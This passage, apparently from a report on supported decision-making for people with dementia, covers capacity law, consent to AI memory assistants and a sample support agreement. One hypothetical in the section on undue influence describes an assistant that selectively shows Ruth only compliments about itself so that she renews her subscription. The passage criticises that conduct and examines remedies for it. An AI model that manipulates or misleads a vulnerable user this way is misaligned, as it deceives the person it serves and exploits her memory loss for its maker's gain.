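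De Sabbata defends much of the Committee's approach by pointing to the failings of guardianship, the system it would replace. Guardianship laws tend to be written as if capacity ends at a particular moment, but someone with dementia may seem lost one day and well aware of things the next. Guardians also struggle to work out what a person would have wanted. Several of the objections to abolishing guardianship therefore apply to guardianship itself.

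Three American bioethicists accept most of the case against guardianship but would keep it as a last resort for people who clearly and consistently cannot decide, even with support. They are concerned with impairments that change over time, as Ruth's and Daniel's do. A court order made soon after Daniel's injury might be justified then but wrong a year later, and guardianship is often difficult to end. It may also harm people by isolating them and leaving them out of practice at deciding. But the bioethicists argue that respect for a person includes a duty to protect them as well as a duty to let them choose, and that abolishing guardianship neglects the duty to protect.

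The middle position seems right about Jess. For a memory assistant, though, the dispute matters less than its tone suggests. Both sides agree that nobody may decide for Ruth now, since she can decide with help. They disagree about what should happen if Ruth later neither accepts nor refuses the assistant, and even then the Committee expects someone to interpret her wishes and act on them. In practice, the two sides differ on what standard that person must follow and who can challenge the result. Neither standard is easy to meet. Research suggests that people who decide for others are poor at predicting what those others would have chosen.

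### Three steps, and an agreement for Ruth

The bioethicists also propose setting up support in three steps. First, the person chooses the areas of life in which they want help. Because the person starts the process, help is less likely to spread into areas where it is unwelcome. Second, they choose the kinds of help, such as having someone take notes at appointments or getting a written list of options. The bioethicists point out that nobody requires an amputee to accept a particular artificial limb, or any at all, and they think the same should hold for a cognitive prosthesis. Third, the person and their supporters write down what they have agreed, so that a doctor or bank can see who is helping with what. They revisit the agreement as the person's abilities change.

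If Ruth needs help to make decisions, it is unclear whether she can validly agree to the arrangement. The bioethicists answer that choosing a trusted helper is simpler than most of the decisions the helper will assist with. Under American law, someone who cannot make a complex medical decision may still be able to appoint a person to make it. The bioethicists' argument is plausible for Ruth's daughter, whom Ruth has known for decades, but less so for a recording device with a privacy policy, so the agreement should not also count as consent to the device.

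A Connecticut bill offers a useful checklist of formalities. According to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the bill would have required an agreement to be written, dated and voluntary, and to describe the types of decision it covered. The person would have had to understand the agreement's nature and effect, and to sign it along with a supporter and two adult witnesses. Ruth's agreement might read as follows.

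> 1. I want help with decisions about medical appointments, medicines and regular bills, but not about whom I see, what I eat or how I spend my day.
> 2. My daughter is my supporter. She may come to appointments, explain things in plain words and go over the choices with me as often as I need. If a choice affects her own money or plans, she will tell me, and my friend from the lunch club will help me instead.
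> 3. I also use a memory assistant. It may record the appointments I choose and answer my questions about them. It is a tool and not my supporter. It may not recommend a choice, sell me anything or agree to anything for me.
> 4. Before an important decision, my daughter and I will check the assistant's answer against a letter, a label or someone who was there.
> 5. The final decision is mine, even if my daughter disagrees or the assistant has a record that I wanted something else.
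> 6. I can change or end any part of this by telling my daughter, my friend or my doctor, even if I do not remember signing it.
> 7. My daughter will read this through with me every three months and after any hospital stay.

The second clause gives Ruth someone else to turn to when her daughter has a stake in the outcome. The sixth is there because Ruth may object to the device without knowing that she agreed to it, and her objection should still count. The third clause records what Ruth wants from the assistant, but the company that makes it has not signed the document, so only her contract with the company or the general law can hold the company to those wishes.

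There is little evidence so far on whether agreements like this improve people's lives. Preliminary studies report greater happiness and confidence, but mostly among people with intellectual disabilities, whose impairments are more stable than Ruth's.

### What people with dementia and their families say

For *A Real Bucket of Worms* (2019), Sinclair, Gersbach and colleagues interviewed 25 people with dementia and 32 relatives in Australia. Most people in both groups wanted the person with dementia to stay involved in decisions for as long as possible, though this did not always mean having the final word. Sarah, 71, did not mind if a decision went against her as long as others recognised that she was still a person with views. Nerium, 87, was relieved to have handed much of the responsibility to her daughter.

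Many participants were alarmed by supported decision-making at first because they assumed an outsider would provide the support. Derek, 72, would not tell a paid supporter his innermost thoughts without knowing what that person would do with them. A memory assistant made by a company is an outsider in much the same sense.

But two men with dementia who were interviewed alone did not immediately think of family for the role. David, aged 63, had watched his sister's children take over her decisions, he thought in their own interest, and he wanted an independent third party and something like an ombudsman. Twenty-one of the 25 people with dementia were interviewed alongside a spouse, parent or child, which can make it harder to express doubts about family, so the general preference for relatives may be weaker than it looks.

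Ruby, who was 67, worried instead that if she did not more or less follow her supporters' suggestions, they might tell her to do as she liked and then leave. Someone who depends on a helper for meals and lifts may find it hard to disagree with them about anything else.

Two smaller sources bear on how to draw up an agreement. In Sussman, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Priorities for supported decision‐making with persons with dementia identified by lived experts*, three people with dementia and eight relatives stressed having enough time to decide. Decisions about daily life and about moving home mattered most to them. *Challenges in Supportive Care Decision-Making in the Context of Alzheimer’s Disease* (Taylor and Turner, 2024) drew on interviews with 24 older people with dementia, 37 carers and 18 professionals. People with dementia and their carers were often not ready to think about future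 care, sometimes because they had not accepted the diagnosis. This is a reason to limit Ruth's first agreement to the help she wants now.

Some of Sinclair and colleagues' participants could not at first see the difference between supported and substitute decision-making. The difference may be unclear, because a daughter who narrows forty restaurants to two helps her mother choose but also makes most of the choice herself.

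### England, Ireland and the United States

England and Wales still rely on best interests. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, others must presume that Ruth can make a decision and may not treat her as unable to until they have taken all practicable steps to help her. If she still cannot decide, someone else decides in her best interests. That person must consult those who care for her where practicable, and must consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, but her wishes are not decisive. In practice, relatives do much of this. *Acceptability of Using a Decision Aid to Support Family Carers* reports that professionals rely on relatives to describe the person's wishes, and that relatives often feel solely responsible for the decision.

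The Act has no formal office of supporter, so whether a supporter must be human hardly arises as a question. It does impose a duty to help people decide. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the ‘support principle’ and assisted dying* (2026) calls this duty the support principle. The Act lets people explain a decision using simple language, visual aids "or any other means", which is broad enough to include software. If Ruth follows a choice about her treatment only when the assistant replays the doctor's explanation, letting her use it is arguably one of the practicable steps the duty requires. Someone who took the assistant away and then found her unable to decide would struggle to defend that finding.

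Software cannot take over the decision. An attorney or court-appointed deputy for health and welfare must be an individual aged at least 18. For property, the Act also allows a trust corporation, a type of company that meets legal conditions for managing other people's assets. English law therefore allows a non-human to make decisions for a person only about property, and only if it is an organisation that can be sued.

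Professionals must have regard to official guidance written before most people owned a smartphone. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* notes that the main Code of Practice has not changed since 2007, and that the government consulted on a replacement in 2022 but did not take it forward. The government announced another consultation in October 2025. The law has changed in the meantime. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty* (2026) followed a Supreme Court judgment in June.

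Ireland has gone further towards the Convention. Its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since April 2023, drops the best-interests standard and matches the level of support to the person's needs. A decision-making assistant explains information and helps the person express a choice, but the person decides. A co-decision-maker makes specified decisions jointly with the person under a registered agreement. If neither is enough, a court can appoint a decision-making representative, who must follow the person's will and preferences as far as practicable. Because the Act keeps this last resort, it still falls short of what the UN Committee demands.

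A co-decision-maker must go along with what the person wants unless serious harm to someone is reasonably foreseeable. In British Columbia, Canada, a representative need not follow the person's current wish if doing so would be unreasonable, which is an easier test to meet. The difference could decide a dispute about a memory assistant. If Ruth refused a device that would probably help her, a relative might well call her refusal unreasonable, but in most cases refusing would not foreseeably cause serious harm.

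The Irish Act's rules for supporters are clearly written for people. A decision-making assistant must be at least 18 years old. A co-decision-maker must be a relative or friend whose personal contact with the person has created a relationship of trust. The Act also generally disqualifies the owner of a care home from being a resident's co-decision-maker, unless the owner is a close relative. A company that charges Ruth a monthly fee would have a similar conflict of interest. An AI assistant can still help a human supporter explain information, which is much of a decision-making assistant's job.

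In the United States, each state makes its own rules. Texas passed the first law recognising supported decision-making agreements in 2015, and 18 states had such a law by late 2024. *State supported decision making laws and court decisions* counts at least 24 states and the District of Columbia as of April 2026, including Kansas, which passed its law this year. Typically, the person signs an agreement with one or more supporters and keeps the right to decide. Texas law protects doctors from liability when they rely on the agreement in good faith.

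Supported decision-making laws generally describe supporters as adults, and Texas requires them to be. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Supported Decision-Making* (2026) defined an adult as "a natural person" of 18 or over, a legal term that excludes companies and software. The bill did not pass in this form. Instead, the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) set up a working group whose topics include how to protect people from supporters' financial and ethical conflicts of interest.

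A model guardianship law could make a memory assistant a reason not to appoint a guardian. It allows a court to appoint one only on clear and convincing evidence that the person cannot manage even with "appropriate supportive services, technological assistance, or supported decision making". Maine and Washington have adopted the model law, and Kansas and Idaho passed versions of it in 2026. The wording treats technology as separate from supported decision-making, so it does not make a memory assistant a supporter. But a judge considering a guardian for Daniel might have to ask whether he could manage with an assistant that reminds him what he has already decided.

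This could help people like Daniel keep their rights, but it could also put pressure on them. A person who is told to accept a recording device or face guardianship is hardly free to refuse.

### A tool, an accommodation or a supporter

As the law stands, a memory assistant can be a tool that Ruth's daughter uses when supporting her. The daughter remains responsible for how she uses it, so if she reads out a wrong answer about a bill without checking it, the mistake is partly hers.

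Letting someone use a memory assistant can also be an accommodation, an adjustment that others make so that a person with a disability can take part on equal terms. Ruth holds the claim to this adjustment, so she might ask her bank to let her record a meeting, or to wait while she looks up what she decided last week. The bank could refuse if this imposed a disproportionate or undue burden.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities treats support in exercising legal capacity as separate from accommodation. States may not limit the right to support by claiming that it is an undue burden, and they must make support available at nominal or no cost. The Committee's definition of support includes accessible information and unusual methods of communication, so a memory assistant might well qualify as support even if it is not a supporter. Governments would then have to give people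 access to it, which matters because devices like the CrossSense glasses are expensive. No country appears to have accepted this obligation for AI assistants.

Whether the law should go further and let software be a supporter in its own right is a harder question, but there are good arguments for it. An assistant is available at any hour and can explain the same letter repeatedly without becoming impatient. This is a real advantage, given how much the people in Sussman and colleagues' groups valued time and freedom from pressure. An assistant also has no inheritance to gain and no interest in selling Ruth's house. It would not leave someone who disagreed with it, as Ruby feared her human supporters would. The UN Committee also wants states to create support for isolated people who have nobody to help them, and software would be much cheaper than a paid professional.

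Some of these advantages are weaker than they look. The assistant will not inherit from Ruth, but its maker profits for as long as she subscribes. It will not quit after an argument, but the company may close or discontinue the product. It can also explain a letter nine times whether or not the law recognizes it as a supporter.

The objections to software as a supporter are mainly about loyalty and accountability. Texas's standard agreement requires a supporter to act loyally and without self-interest. A daughter can understand this duty, and if she breaks it, a court or another relative can hold her to account. Software cannot owe a duty, pay compensation or explain itself to a judge. If it were Ruth's official supporter and a decision turned out badly, she might have no one to blame but herself, because the decision was legally hers. Its maker could also change its behaviour overnight with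 an update, in effect giving her a new supporter she had never chosen.

Still, an assistant is less neutral than a notebook. The bioethicists observe that a supporter, unlike a notebook, has beliefs to impose and may influence the person for better or worse. Whatever the law calls it, an assistant that chooses what Ruth hears and how it is worded falls somewhere between the two.

The best arrangement for now is to treat the assistant as a tool or an accommodation and place duties on the company behind it. English law's treatment of trust corporations suggests how this might develop. A regulated company could accept a duty of loyalty to its users, keep its sales staff away from users' records and carry insurance against harmful errors. The company would then be accountable, and it would make sense to ask whether it should have a formal role. Isolated people would still need a human to turn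 to when the assistant itself was the problem.

### Undue influence by a vendor

Undue influence is pressure or manipulation that makes a decision no longer the person's own. The UN Committee looks for signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between the supporter and the person supported. It also insists that protection leave people free to take risks and make mistakes, so Ruth can buy a foolish gadget if she wants it.

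Suspicion of undue influence usually falls on someone close to the person. Chris, whose wife had dementia, called supported decision-making "a real bucket of worms" because a carer motivated by money could arrange things for their own benefit. Sinclair and colleagues took their title from his phrase. A vendor is never present when the person makes a decision, so any influence it has comes through the product.

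Suppose Ruth's subscription to the assistant is due for renewal, and she asks it whether she likes having it. Its record holds seven complaints and four compliments she has made about it. The assistant shows her only two of the compliments. Both are accurate, and each links to the conversation it came from. Ruth concludes that she likes the assistant and lets the subscription renew. A human salesman who did this would be deceiving her, even though everything he said was true.

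This could happen without anyone at the company planning it. Engineers who adjust the assistant to reduce cancellations may end up with a version that favours cheerful memories. An assistant might also learn to bring up the renewal in the evening, when Ruth is tired and more likely to agree. A person with good recall would find these sales tactics irritating, but Ruth may have no other account of her own opinions to compare with what the assistant tells her.

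English courts can set aside a contract that someone obtained by undue influence. They may presume such influence when one party placed trust and confidence in the other and the transaction calls for an explanation. The stronger party must then show that the other decided freely. This rule might help Ruth if she had signed over her savings. The rule fits less well when the company has nudged her a little every day and the visible result is an ordinary monthly payment.

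Regulators can act without waiting for a user to sue. According to the United Nations note, the Convention requires governments to regulate private companies that develop AI, because it obliges states to eliminate discrimination by private enterprises. The European Union's AI Act is more specific, banning AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

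The ban covers a system only if it materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. The distortion can be the system's purpose or just its effect, so a regulator would not need to prove that anyone at the company meant to take advantage of Ruth. If she would otherwise have cancelled, the selective answer probably distorted her behaviour, and it worked because of her memory loss.

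Harm is harder to establish. A subscription at the CrossSense rate costs about £600 a year, which is significant on a small pension but perhaps not on a large one. The Act's preamble says that harm can accumulate over time, which favours Ruth, but also that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves. The ban would almost certainly cover an assistant that persuaded people with dementia to hand over their savings, but it might not cover one that merely made itself hard to give up.

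It would be safer for the assistant not to answer questions about its own future. When Ruth asks whether she should keep it, the assistant could give her the complete list of her remarks and suggest that she talk to her daughter or her friend. The company should also log what the assistant retrieved and what it left out, and let Ruth or someone she chooses take a copy. Otherwise, if she has a complaint, the company may hold the only evidence of what the assistant told her.

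## Judging capacity and obtaining consent when the device does the remembering

English law presumes that Ruth can decide for herself whether to keep a memory assistant. Anyone with good reason to doubt this must ask whether she can make this decision at the time she needs to make it. Neither a low score on a memory test nor her diagnosis is enough to settle this. The same presumption applies to Daniel, even though he forgets new information faster than she does.

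### The four-part test

Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Failing at any one of these is enough. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option and of not deciding. For a memory assistant, this would probably include that it picks up visitors' voices, that a company may hold the recordings and that some of its answers will be wrong. Ruth does not have to know how it turns speech into text.

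The Act sets a low bar for retention, and a person with memory loss who can hold the information only for a short time may still be able to decide. Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* has the same rule. According to the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, the official guidance of 2007, the person must keep the information in mind long enough to make an effective decision, so the time they need depends on the decision. The Code gives the example of Walter, who has dementia and cannot always remember his great-grandchildren's names. His solicitor is satisfied that he can decide to buy each of them premium bonds.

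The 2022 draft of a new Code describes a case closer to Daniel's. Mr R, who has early-onset dementia, loses new information after about an hour. He wants to sign a document appointing someone to make future decisions for him, but he cannot tell his solicitor what the document is. She explains it, he remembers the explanation for the next hour, and he signs. By the same reasoning, Ruth's decision on Monday is not defective merely because she has forgotten it by Friday.

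The draft never replaced the 2007 Code, but Mental Capacity Law and Policy advises professionals to depart from the Code where later court decisions have made the meaning of the Act clear. One such point is the order of the questions. The 2007 Code begins with whether the person has an impairment of the mind or brain, whereas the draft begins with whether they can make the decision and turns to the impairment and its effects only if they cannot. The Supreme Court endorsed the second order in 2021, in *A Local Authority v JB*. It is better for Ruth, because an assessor who starts from "Alzheimer's" may take every hesitation for a symptom.

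Researchers, and some clinicians, use a structured interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. Like the English test, it covers understanding, reasoning and expressing a choice, but it replaces retention with appreciation, the ability to see that the information applies to oneself. Anosognosia can undermine appreciation. Ruth might correctly explain that the assistant helps people who forget things, but say that she doesn't forget things herself. An English assessor would consider this under "using or weighing" information. Under the draft Code, a lack of insight into an illness does not in itself show incapacity, and Ruth may have a reason for refusing the assistant that does not depend on insight, such as not wanting a microphone in her kitchen.

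### Testing with the device switched on

The Code lists notebooks, photographs, videos and voice recorders among the things that can help people record and retain information. An assistant that replays a doctor's explanation serves the same purpose as a voice recorder. The 2022 draft adds computers to the list, which probably changes little, since the 2007 Code already mentions computer support as a way of explaining a decision.

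Someone who retains information only through a device can therefore probably pass, provided they can weigh that information themselves. Suppose Daniel is choosing between two operations. If he forgets the risks of the first by the time he hears about the second, he cannot compare them, however often the assistant repeats both. He is doing the weighing himself if he can look at a short list on a screen and reason across it. Nobody expects a house buyer to recite the terms of a mortgage from memory, and it would be odd to hold Daniel to a higher standard because he has a brain injury, even if a strict reader of the Act might object that the information is on the screen and not in his mind.

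One reason to assess Daniel with the device on is the duty to support him before finding him unable to decide. Another is that an assessment without it would mostly measure his memory, which everyone already knows is poor. In *Assistive technologies for people with dementia*, Bennett, McDonald and colleagues (2017) ask whether such technology could extend the period in which a person with dementia can make their own healthcare decisions. It might, but a finding that Daniel can decide with the device would hold only under the conditions in which he was tested. If he can decide with the assistant but its battery is flat, the doctor should wait for it to charge.

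The assistant that holds the facts may also shape Daniel's answer. It might put the benefits first, shorten a serious risk to four words, or leave out the option of doing nothing. Daniel's reasoning would then be sound but based on a slanted list. An assessor can guard against this by agreeing the wording beforehand and having the device display only that. The Code recommends repeating the explanation and checking answers by asking in a different way. With a device, it makes sense to reverse the order of the options as well, to check that Daniel is weighing them and not just preferring whichever operation comes first on the screen.

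The assistant should play no part in testing a person's capacity to decide whether to have it. Otherwise the assessor would be relying on the product for information about its own risks, and would be recording Daniel before he had agreed to it. A printed card can hold the information just as well.

A good interview can mislead an assessor after a brain injury. The draft Code describes Ms L, who gives measured answers about why she should follow a restricted diet and shortly afterwards buys several bars of chocolate from a machine. A person who cannot understand or weigh the mismatch between what they say and what they do may lack capacity for that decision, but only clear evidence of a repeated mismatch would justify this conclusion. Daniel, for example, might promise to pause the recorder when friends confide in him but never do it. An assessor could be tempted to look for proof in the assistant's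 record, but that would be a new use of Daniel's recordings, and he should have the chance to refuse it.

It also matters whether agreeing to a recorder is one decision or many. For an isolated decision, the draft Code suggests waiting until the person can make it. For recurring decisions, such as those involved in managing diabetes, it suggests looking at the person's capacity over the whole period, and treating someone who can decide only occasionally as lacking capacity, especially when the consequences are serious. Installing a recorder is an isolated decision, while leaving it on is closer to a recurring one. If Ruth could discuss the recorder sensibly for an hour each morning but was bewildered by it for the rest of the day, a consent form signed during that hour would be a weak basis for recording her other fifteen waking hours.

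### German studies of enhanced consent

In *Supported Decision-Making in Persons With Dementia*, the German researchers Wied, Haberstroh and colleagues (2021) tried to find out how much a better conversation could help patients decide about a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from the spine with a needle. In their procedure, the doctor moved the talk from her office to a quiet occupational-therapy room and left her phones outside. She repeated key words from one sentence to the next, avoided technical terms and pointed to a drawing that showed where the needle goes in. After each part she handed over a list of keywords, asked the patient to summarise what they had heard and took the list back. Patients then sorted cards, each naming a risk or a benefit, by how much it mattered to them, and explained the ones they had called important. They usually signed later, after a chance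 to reread the information, perhaps with someone they trusted.

Fourteen people with suspected dementia took part. The researchers stopped one session because the patient was very distressed. They included ten people in the study, aged 54 to 78, of whom four turned out to have mild cognitive impairment and six dementia. The study aimed to refine the tools, so it cannot show whether they improved anyone's capacity. The first version put all the keywords on a single list, and patients kept searching it for the right line, so the team split it into three. Ruth would probably have the same trouble with a settings page that had twenty switches.

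Dementia researchers like tools that support informed consent. In a survey by Wied, Poth and colleagues (2021), *How do dementia researchers view support tools for informed consent procedures*, 19 researchers from Germany and Portugal rated plain language and a person-centred attitude highest. Results from patients are more mixed. *Project DECIDE, part II* (Florack, Abele and colleagues, 2023) draws on a randomised trial by Poth and colleagues that included 30 people with Alzheimer's disease, 14 with support and 16 without. Support raised understanding scores by about 0.58 standard deviations but made no clinically relevant difference to overall capacity.

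The newest study, *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* (Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging about pictures. It compared 30 patients with 30 people who had no cognitive impairment. The patients scored lower only on understanding, and only slightly (5.08 against 5.50 out of 6). Half the patients, chosen at random, also saw a brain scan, a diagram of a drug's effect and the drug itself in its box, but these aids brought no significant improvement. With about 15 people in each half, and scores already close to the maximum, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. More than half the patients were university graduates, so the group may have needed less help than most patients.

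The understanding score depends most on memory, because patients earn full marks by repeating what the interviewer has told them. In Vossberg and colleagues' study, it rose with patients' ability to recall a word list after a delay (a correlation of 0.42), but the reasoning score did not. Some of what looks like poor understanding may therefore be poor recall, which a card or a device can make up for. Wied and colleagues cite an experiment by Rubright and colleagues in which a memory aid summarising the key points improved understanding. Another, by Mittal and colleagues, found that a slideshow worked no better than an improved printed form, though patients who heard the explanation again scored higher.

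Lists and plain words take little effort, and they are worth using with Ruth and Daniel for that reason alone, but there is little evidence that they will improve poor reasoning. Florack and colleagues therefore designed a trial of the setting instead, comparing the same conversation at home and in a memory clinic, with a planned 80 participants. They expected the familiar setting to help people reason. Even if it doesn't, Ruth's kitchen is a sensible place to ask her about a device that will sit there, because she can point at things.

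### Separate permissions, each explained back

The question "Do you agree to use the assistant?" is too broad, because Ruth may want some of its functions and dislike others. At least five permissions are worth asking about separately.

| Permission | What it allows | A question for Ruth | What she keeps if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The device picks up speech in the room | What happens when this light is on? | Alarms and typed notes |
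| Storing | The words remain after the conversation ends | Where will today's talk be next month? | Help during the conversation itself |
| Inferring | Software draws conclusions, for example that she is missing tablets | What might it work out that you never told it? | Her own words, when she asks for them |
| Sharing | Her daughter, a doctor or company staff can see the record | Who could read this, and what would they find? | Private use |
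| Acting | The assistant moves appointments or orders prescriptions | What could it do without asking you first? | Reminders to do these things herself |

Not every product can separate these functions. REMORA, for example, relies on inference to build its memory store, so a user who refused all inference would have little left in it. Someone should tell Ruth this plainly and let her refuse the whole product. A company that bundles the permissions for convenience asks her to accept the most intrusive one to get the most useful one.

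The questions in the table are open because "yes" is poor evidence of understanding. The Code advises assessors to avoid questions that need only a yes or no, and to check after a few minutes that the person can give a rough explanation. It also warns them not to mistake politeness for understanding, which is a risk with Ruth, who is 74 and used to being agreeable to visitors. "It listens, and then it tells me later what the doctor said" would be a good answer from her about recording and storing. She should have the keyword card in front of her while she answers, or the exercise will become another memory test.

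If Ruth cannot explain a permission, the next step is to explain it differently. Wied and colleagues use a model in which support can have three outcomes. The person may become able to decide. They may improve but need different or better help, so the helper changes the support and tries again. Or they may not improve, and only in this case does someone else have to consider deciding for them, which in England means deciding in their best interests. The outcome can differ between permissions. If Ruth can decide about recording but not about inference, it is sensible to leave inference off.

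Whoever leads the conversation should write down their judgement and the reasons for it. The draft Code notes that it can be just as important to record that someone did have capacity, particularly if their ability fluctuates and others may question the decision later. A useful note would give the date and time, who was in the room, what aids Ruth used, which permissions she refused and what she said, in her own words. "I don't want to keep ringing Dr Patel to ask what he said" is much better evidence than a ticked box. At least one copy should be on paper in Ruth's house, not just in the assistant.

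### Asking again and noticing refusal

A signature records consent at one moment, but a memory assistant runs for months. In 2007, the nursing researcher Jan Dewing proposed an alternative, process consent, for research with people who have dementia. The researcher first learns from people who know the person how that person usually shows pleasure, boredom or unease. The researcher then works out whether the person can legally consent to the activity and, if not, on what basis they might take part. Next, the researcher asks for initial consent in whatever form suits the person. The researcher keeps checking for consent throughout the activity, and finally gives feedback to the person's carers and makes sure they have support.

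Process consent suits a memory assistant because it does not depend on the user remembering the first conversation. *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia* describes a recent technology pilot in Italy, the Netherlands and Taiwan that took a similar approach. The researchers monitored consent throughout and gave the wishes of the person with dementia precedence over the family's.

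Checking means looking for assent and dissent, which are signs of agreement or refusal in someone who may not be able to give legal consent. Assent has to be something the person does. If Ruth sits quietly while the recorder runs, she may be content, or she may not have noticed it. She gives better evidence of assent if she asks it a question or carries it to the table before the doctor rings. Neither kind of sign proves capacity, as the Code points out about people who go along with what others propose.

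People often show dissent through what they do. Ruth might put a tea towel over the device, shut it in a drawer or take her phone calls in the hall. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, such as needing the socket for the kettle. The Code gives the example of Ms Dodd, who cannot speak after a road accident. She points to choose her food, and her behaviour shows that she likes her day centre and does not want to go swimming. When she needs hospital treatment, her mother reads her distress as a refusal, while her father thinks she lacks the capacity to refuse. The clinician meets her several times, with the help of someone from the day centre who knows how she communicates.

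Ruth's daughter can act on signs of refusal sooner than that clinician can, because missing an operation may harm Ms Dodd's health, while leaving a recorder off for an evening usually does Ruth very little harm. One clear sign of refusal should be enough to pause the recorder, and a few ambiguous signs should be enough to raise the matter with Ruth. Even without such signs, someone should ask for her consent again whenever circumstances change, such as after a hospital stay, when a new carer starts, or when a software update adds a function she has never heard of.

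### When the user has forgotten agreeing

Suppose Ruth agrees to the recorder on Monday, for good reasons and after a full explanation. On Friday evening, when she is alone, she notices a small red light on the dresser. She does not recognise the device, and she is frightened that someone has put it there to spy on her.

The assistant should stop recording at once, before it explains anything. If it keeps recording while pointing out that she agreed on Monday, it uses an agreement she cannot remember to override her current objection. Playing back her agreement might reassure her, but it might also frighten her more by proving that the device has been listening. It is safer to say briefly that it has stopped, that it is a memory aid, and that her daughter can tell her about it. A switch or lens cap that she can work by hand is better still, because a frightened person may not think to speak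 to the device.

Someone she trusts should then ask her again when she is calm. She may have been alarmed because she didn't know what the device was. If so, a card in her own handwriting ("This is mine. It helps me remember the doctor.") may prevent the alarm next time. But if she understands the full explanation and still dislikes being recorded, her new decision replaces Monday's.

The assistant should stop recording when Ruth panics on Friday, because it can start again on Saturday morning, whereas an evening spent in fear of her own kitchen may put her off the device for good. It could miss something important while it is off, and one could argue that Ruth's considered view on Monday was more her own than her panic on Friday. These objections have some force when stopping would do serious harm. A later section discusses whether earlier wishes should ever prevail over present ones.

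If Ruth is still alarmed every few days despite the card and the explanations, repeating them is no longer a solution. Even if they calm her each time, she will spend a good part of her week being frightened and then reassured. Her daughter could limit the device to appointments, when someone else is present to explain it. If that fails too, Ruth is better off without it, even if she agrees to it whenever she is asked. Daniel can decide again within a minute or two of rereading his reasons, so a moment of surprise need not end the arrangement, but his recorder, like Ruth's device, should stop first.

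### Visitors, carers and data protection

Ruth's consent covers only Ruth. A friend who comes to tea and talks about her divorce has not agreed to be recorded, and even if she sees a sign on the tablet saying that it is recording, nobody has asked whether she minds. Ruth cannot reliably warn people because she may forget that the device is there. The simplest arrangement is to keep recording off by default and start it for a named purpose, such as an appointment, after everyone in the room has agreed. Visitors should be able to refuse without giving a reason, and Ruth should know before she buys the device that some will.

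An agency may tell paid carers that recording is part of the job, and carers who could lose shifts by refusing are not choosing freely. Some will welcome a record that protects them from false accusations. Others will stop chatting, and for someone who lives alone, losing that conversation may matter more than forgetting a detail. Ruth's friends from the lunch club may have memory problems too, and each needs the same care over consent that she does.

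The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whose consent rules the United Kingdom has largely kept, gives health information special protection. A company may process it only on a limited set of grounds. For a consumer product, the most natural ground is explicit consent, a clear statement of agreement to a specified use. Silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. The company must be able to prove that it has consent and make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. If Ruth agreed by talking to someone in her kitchen, a cancellation form that requires a password she has forgotten would not meet that standard.

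The regulation does not apply to what people do purely for personal or household reasons, so Ruth probably breaks no data protection rule by keeping a recording of her tea party. The company that stores and analyses the recording is not exempt. If her friend mentions a cancer diagnosis, the company holds health information about someone who has no relationship with it and has not consented. A system that recognises people by their voices may create a further problem, because the law also gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone. Processing everything on a device in the house would ease some of these difficulties, though the friend might still mind being recorded.

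California and several other American states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so someone who uses a device lawfully in one state may be prosecuted for using it in another. The regulation has special rules for children's consent but none for adults who lack capacity. If Ruth can no longer decide, national capacity law determines who, if anyone, may consent for her.

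### Planning for technology in advance

Bennett and colleagues point out that advance care planning, in which people set down their wishes about future treatment, has rarely covered technology. They quote the legal scholar Karen Eltis, who argues that people can and should decide about assistive technologies at the time of diagnosis. Their abilities are at their best then, but many people have just had a shock and do not want to discuss the future at all, as Taylor and Turner's interviews showed.

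Clara Berridge of the University of Washington and her colleagues built a web tool for this conversation, called Let's Talk Tech. A person with mild Alzheimer's disease and their care partner use it together to learn what technologies such as location trackers, cameras and sensors do, discuss which ones the person would accept, and save the answers. In a pilot with 29 pairs, care partners knew the person's preferences better afterward. The study had no comparison group, and it did not follow the pairs for the years needed to see whether anyone respected those preferences once the person could no longer defend them.

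Some evidence from medical planning suggests that help with the writing is worthwhile. Universität Siegen's final report on the DECIDE project, *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, describes a survey of 289 patients at two German memory clinics. Fifty-nine percent had an advance directive, but only 24% met the standard for informed consent, which required that the person had capacity, had enough information and chose freely. The researchers then compared 127 patients who were offered planning help with 154 who were not, and found that valid directives were more common among those offered help. This was probably due to the help, since the groups had not differed in valid directives beforehand, although they had differed in how many people had any directive.

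Ruth's plan could be a page long. It might say that she accepts recording at medical appointments but never wants a camera in her bedroom, that her daughter may see her appointments but not her conversations with friends, and that someone should take a device away if she seems frightened of it. Her reasons are worth including because the technology will change. "I don't want to be overheard when I'm on the phone" will still make sense in ten years, when a refusal of "smart speakers" may mean nothing.

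### Ruth's first month

The following schedule shows how these pieces might be combined if Ruth starts in January 2027. No study has established the right intervals, and these are short because the device is new to her. All but one of the conversations are in the morning, when she is at her best.

| Date | What happens | What her daughter writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 January | In the kitchen, Ruth and her daughter discuss recording and storing, with a card for each. Ruth explains them back, and again ten minutes later. Nobody signs anything. | Ruth's own words, and her worry about "people listening in" |
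| Tuesday 5 January | Ruth rereads the cards with her friend from the lunch club. She still wants to try, and signs for medical appointments only. | The time, who was there, and what she left out |
| Friday 8 January | At four in the afternoon her daughter points to the device and asks what it is. Ruth is unsure. Her daughter explains, and they add a label in Ruth's handwriting. | That afternoons are harder |
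| Wednesday 13 January | The doctor agrees to recording, and Ruth presses the button herself. That evening she asks the assistant about the new dose, and checks its answer against the label. | That she used it without prompting |
| Monday 18 January | The friend asks about the device, with the daughter out of the house. They look at one inference the assistant could draw from the appointment. Ruth calls it nosy and refuses. | Inference stays off |
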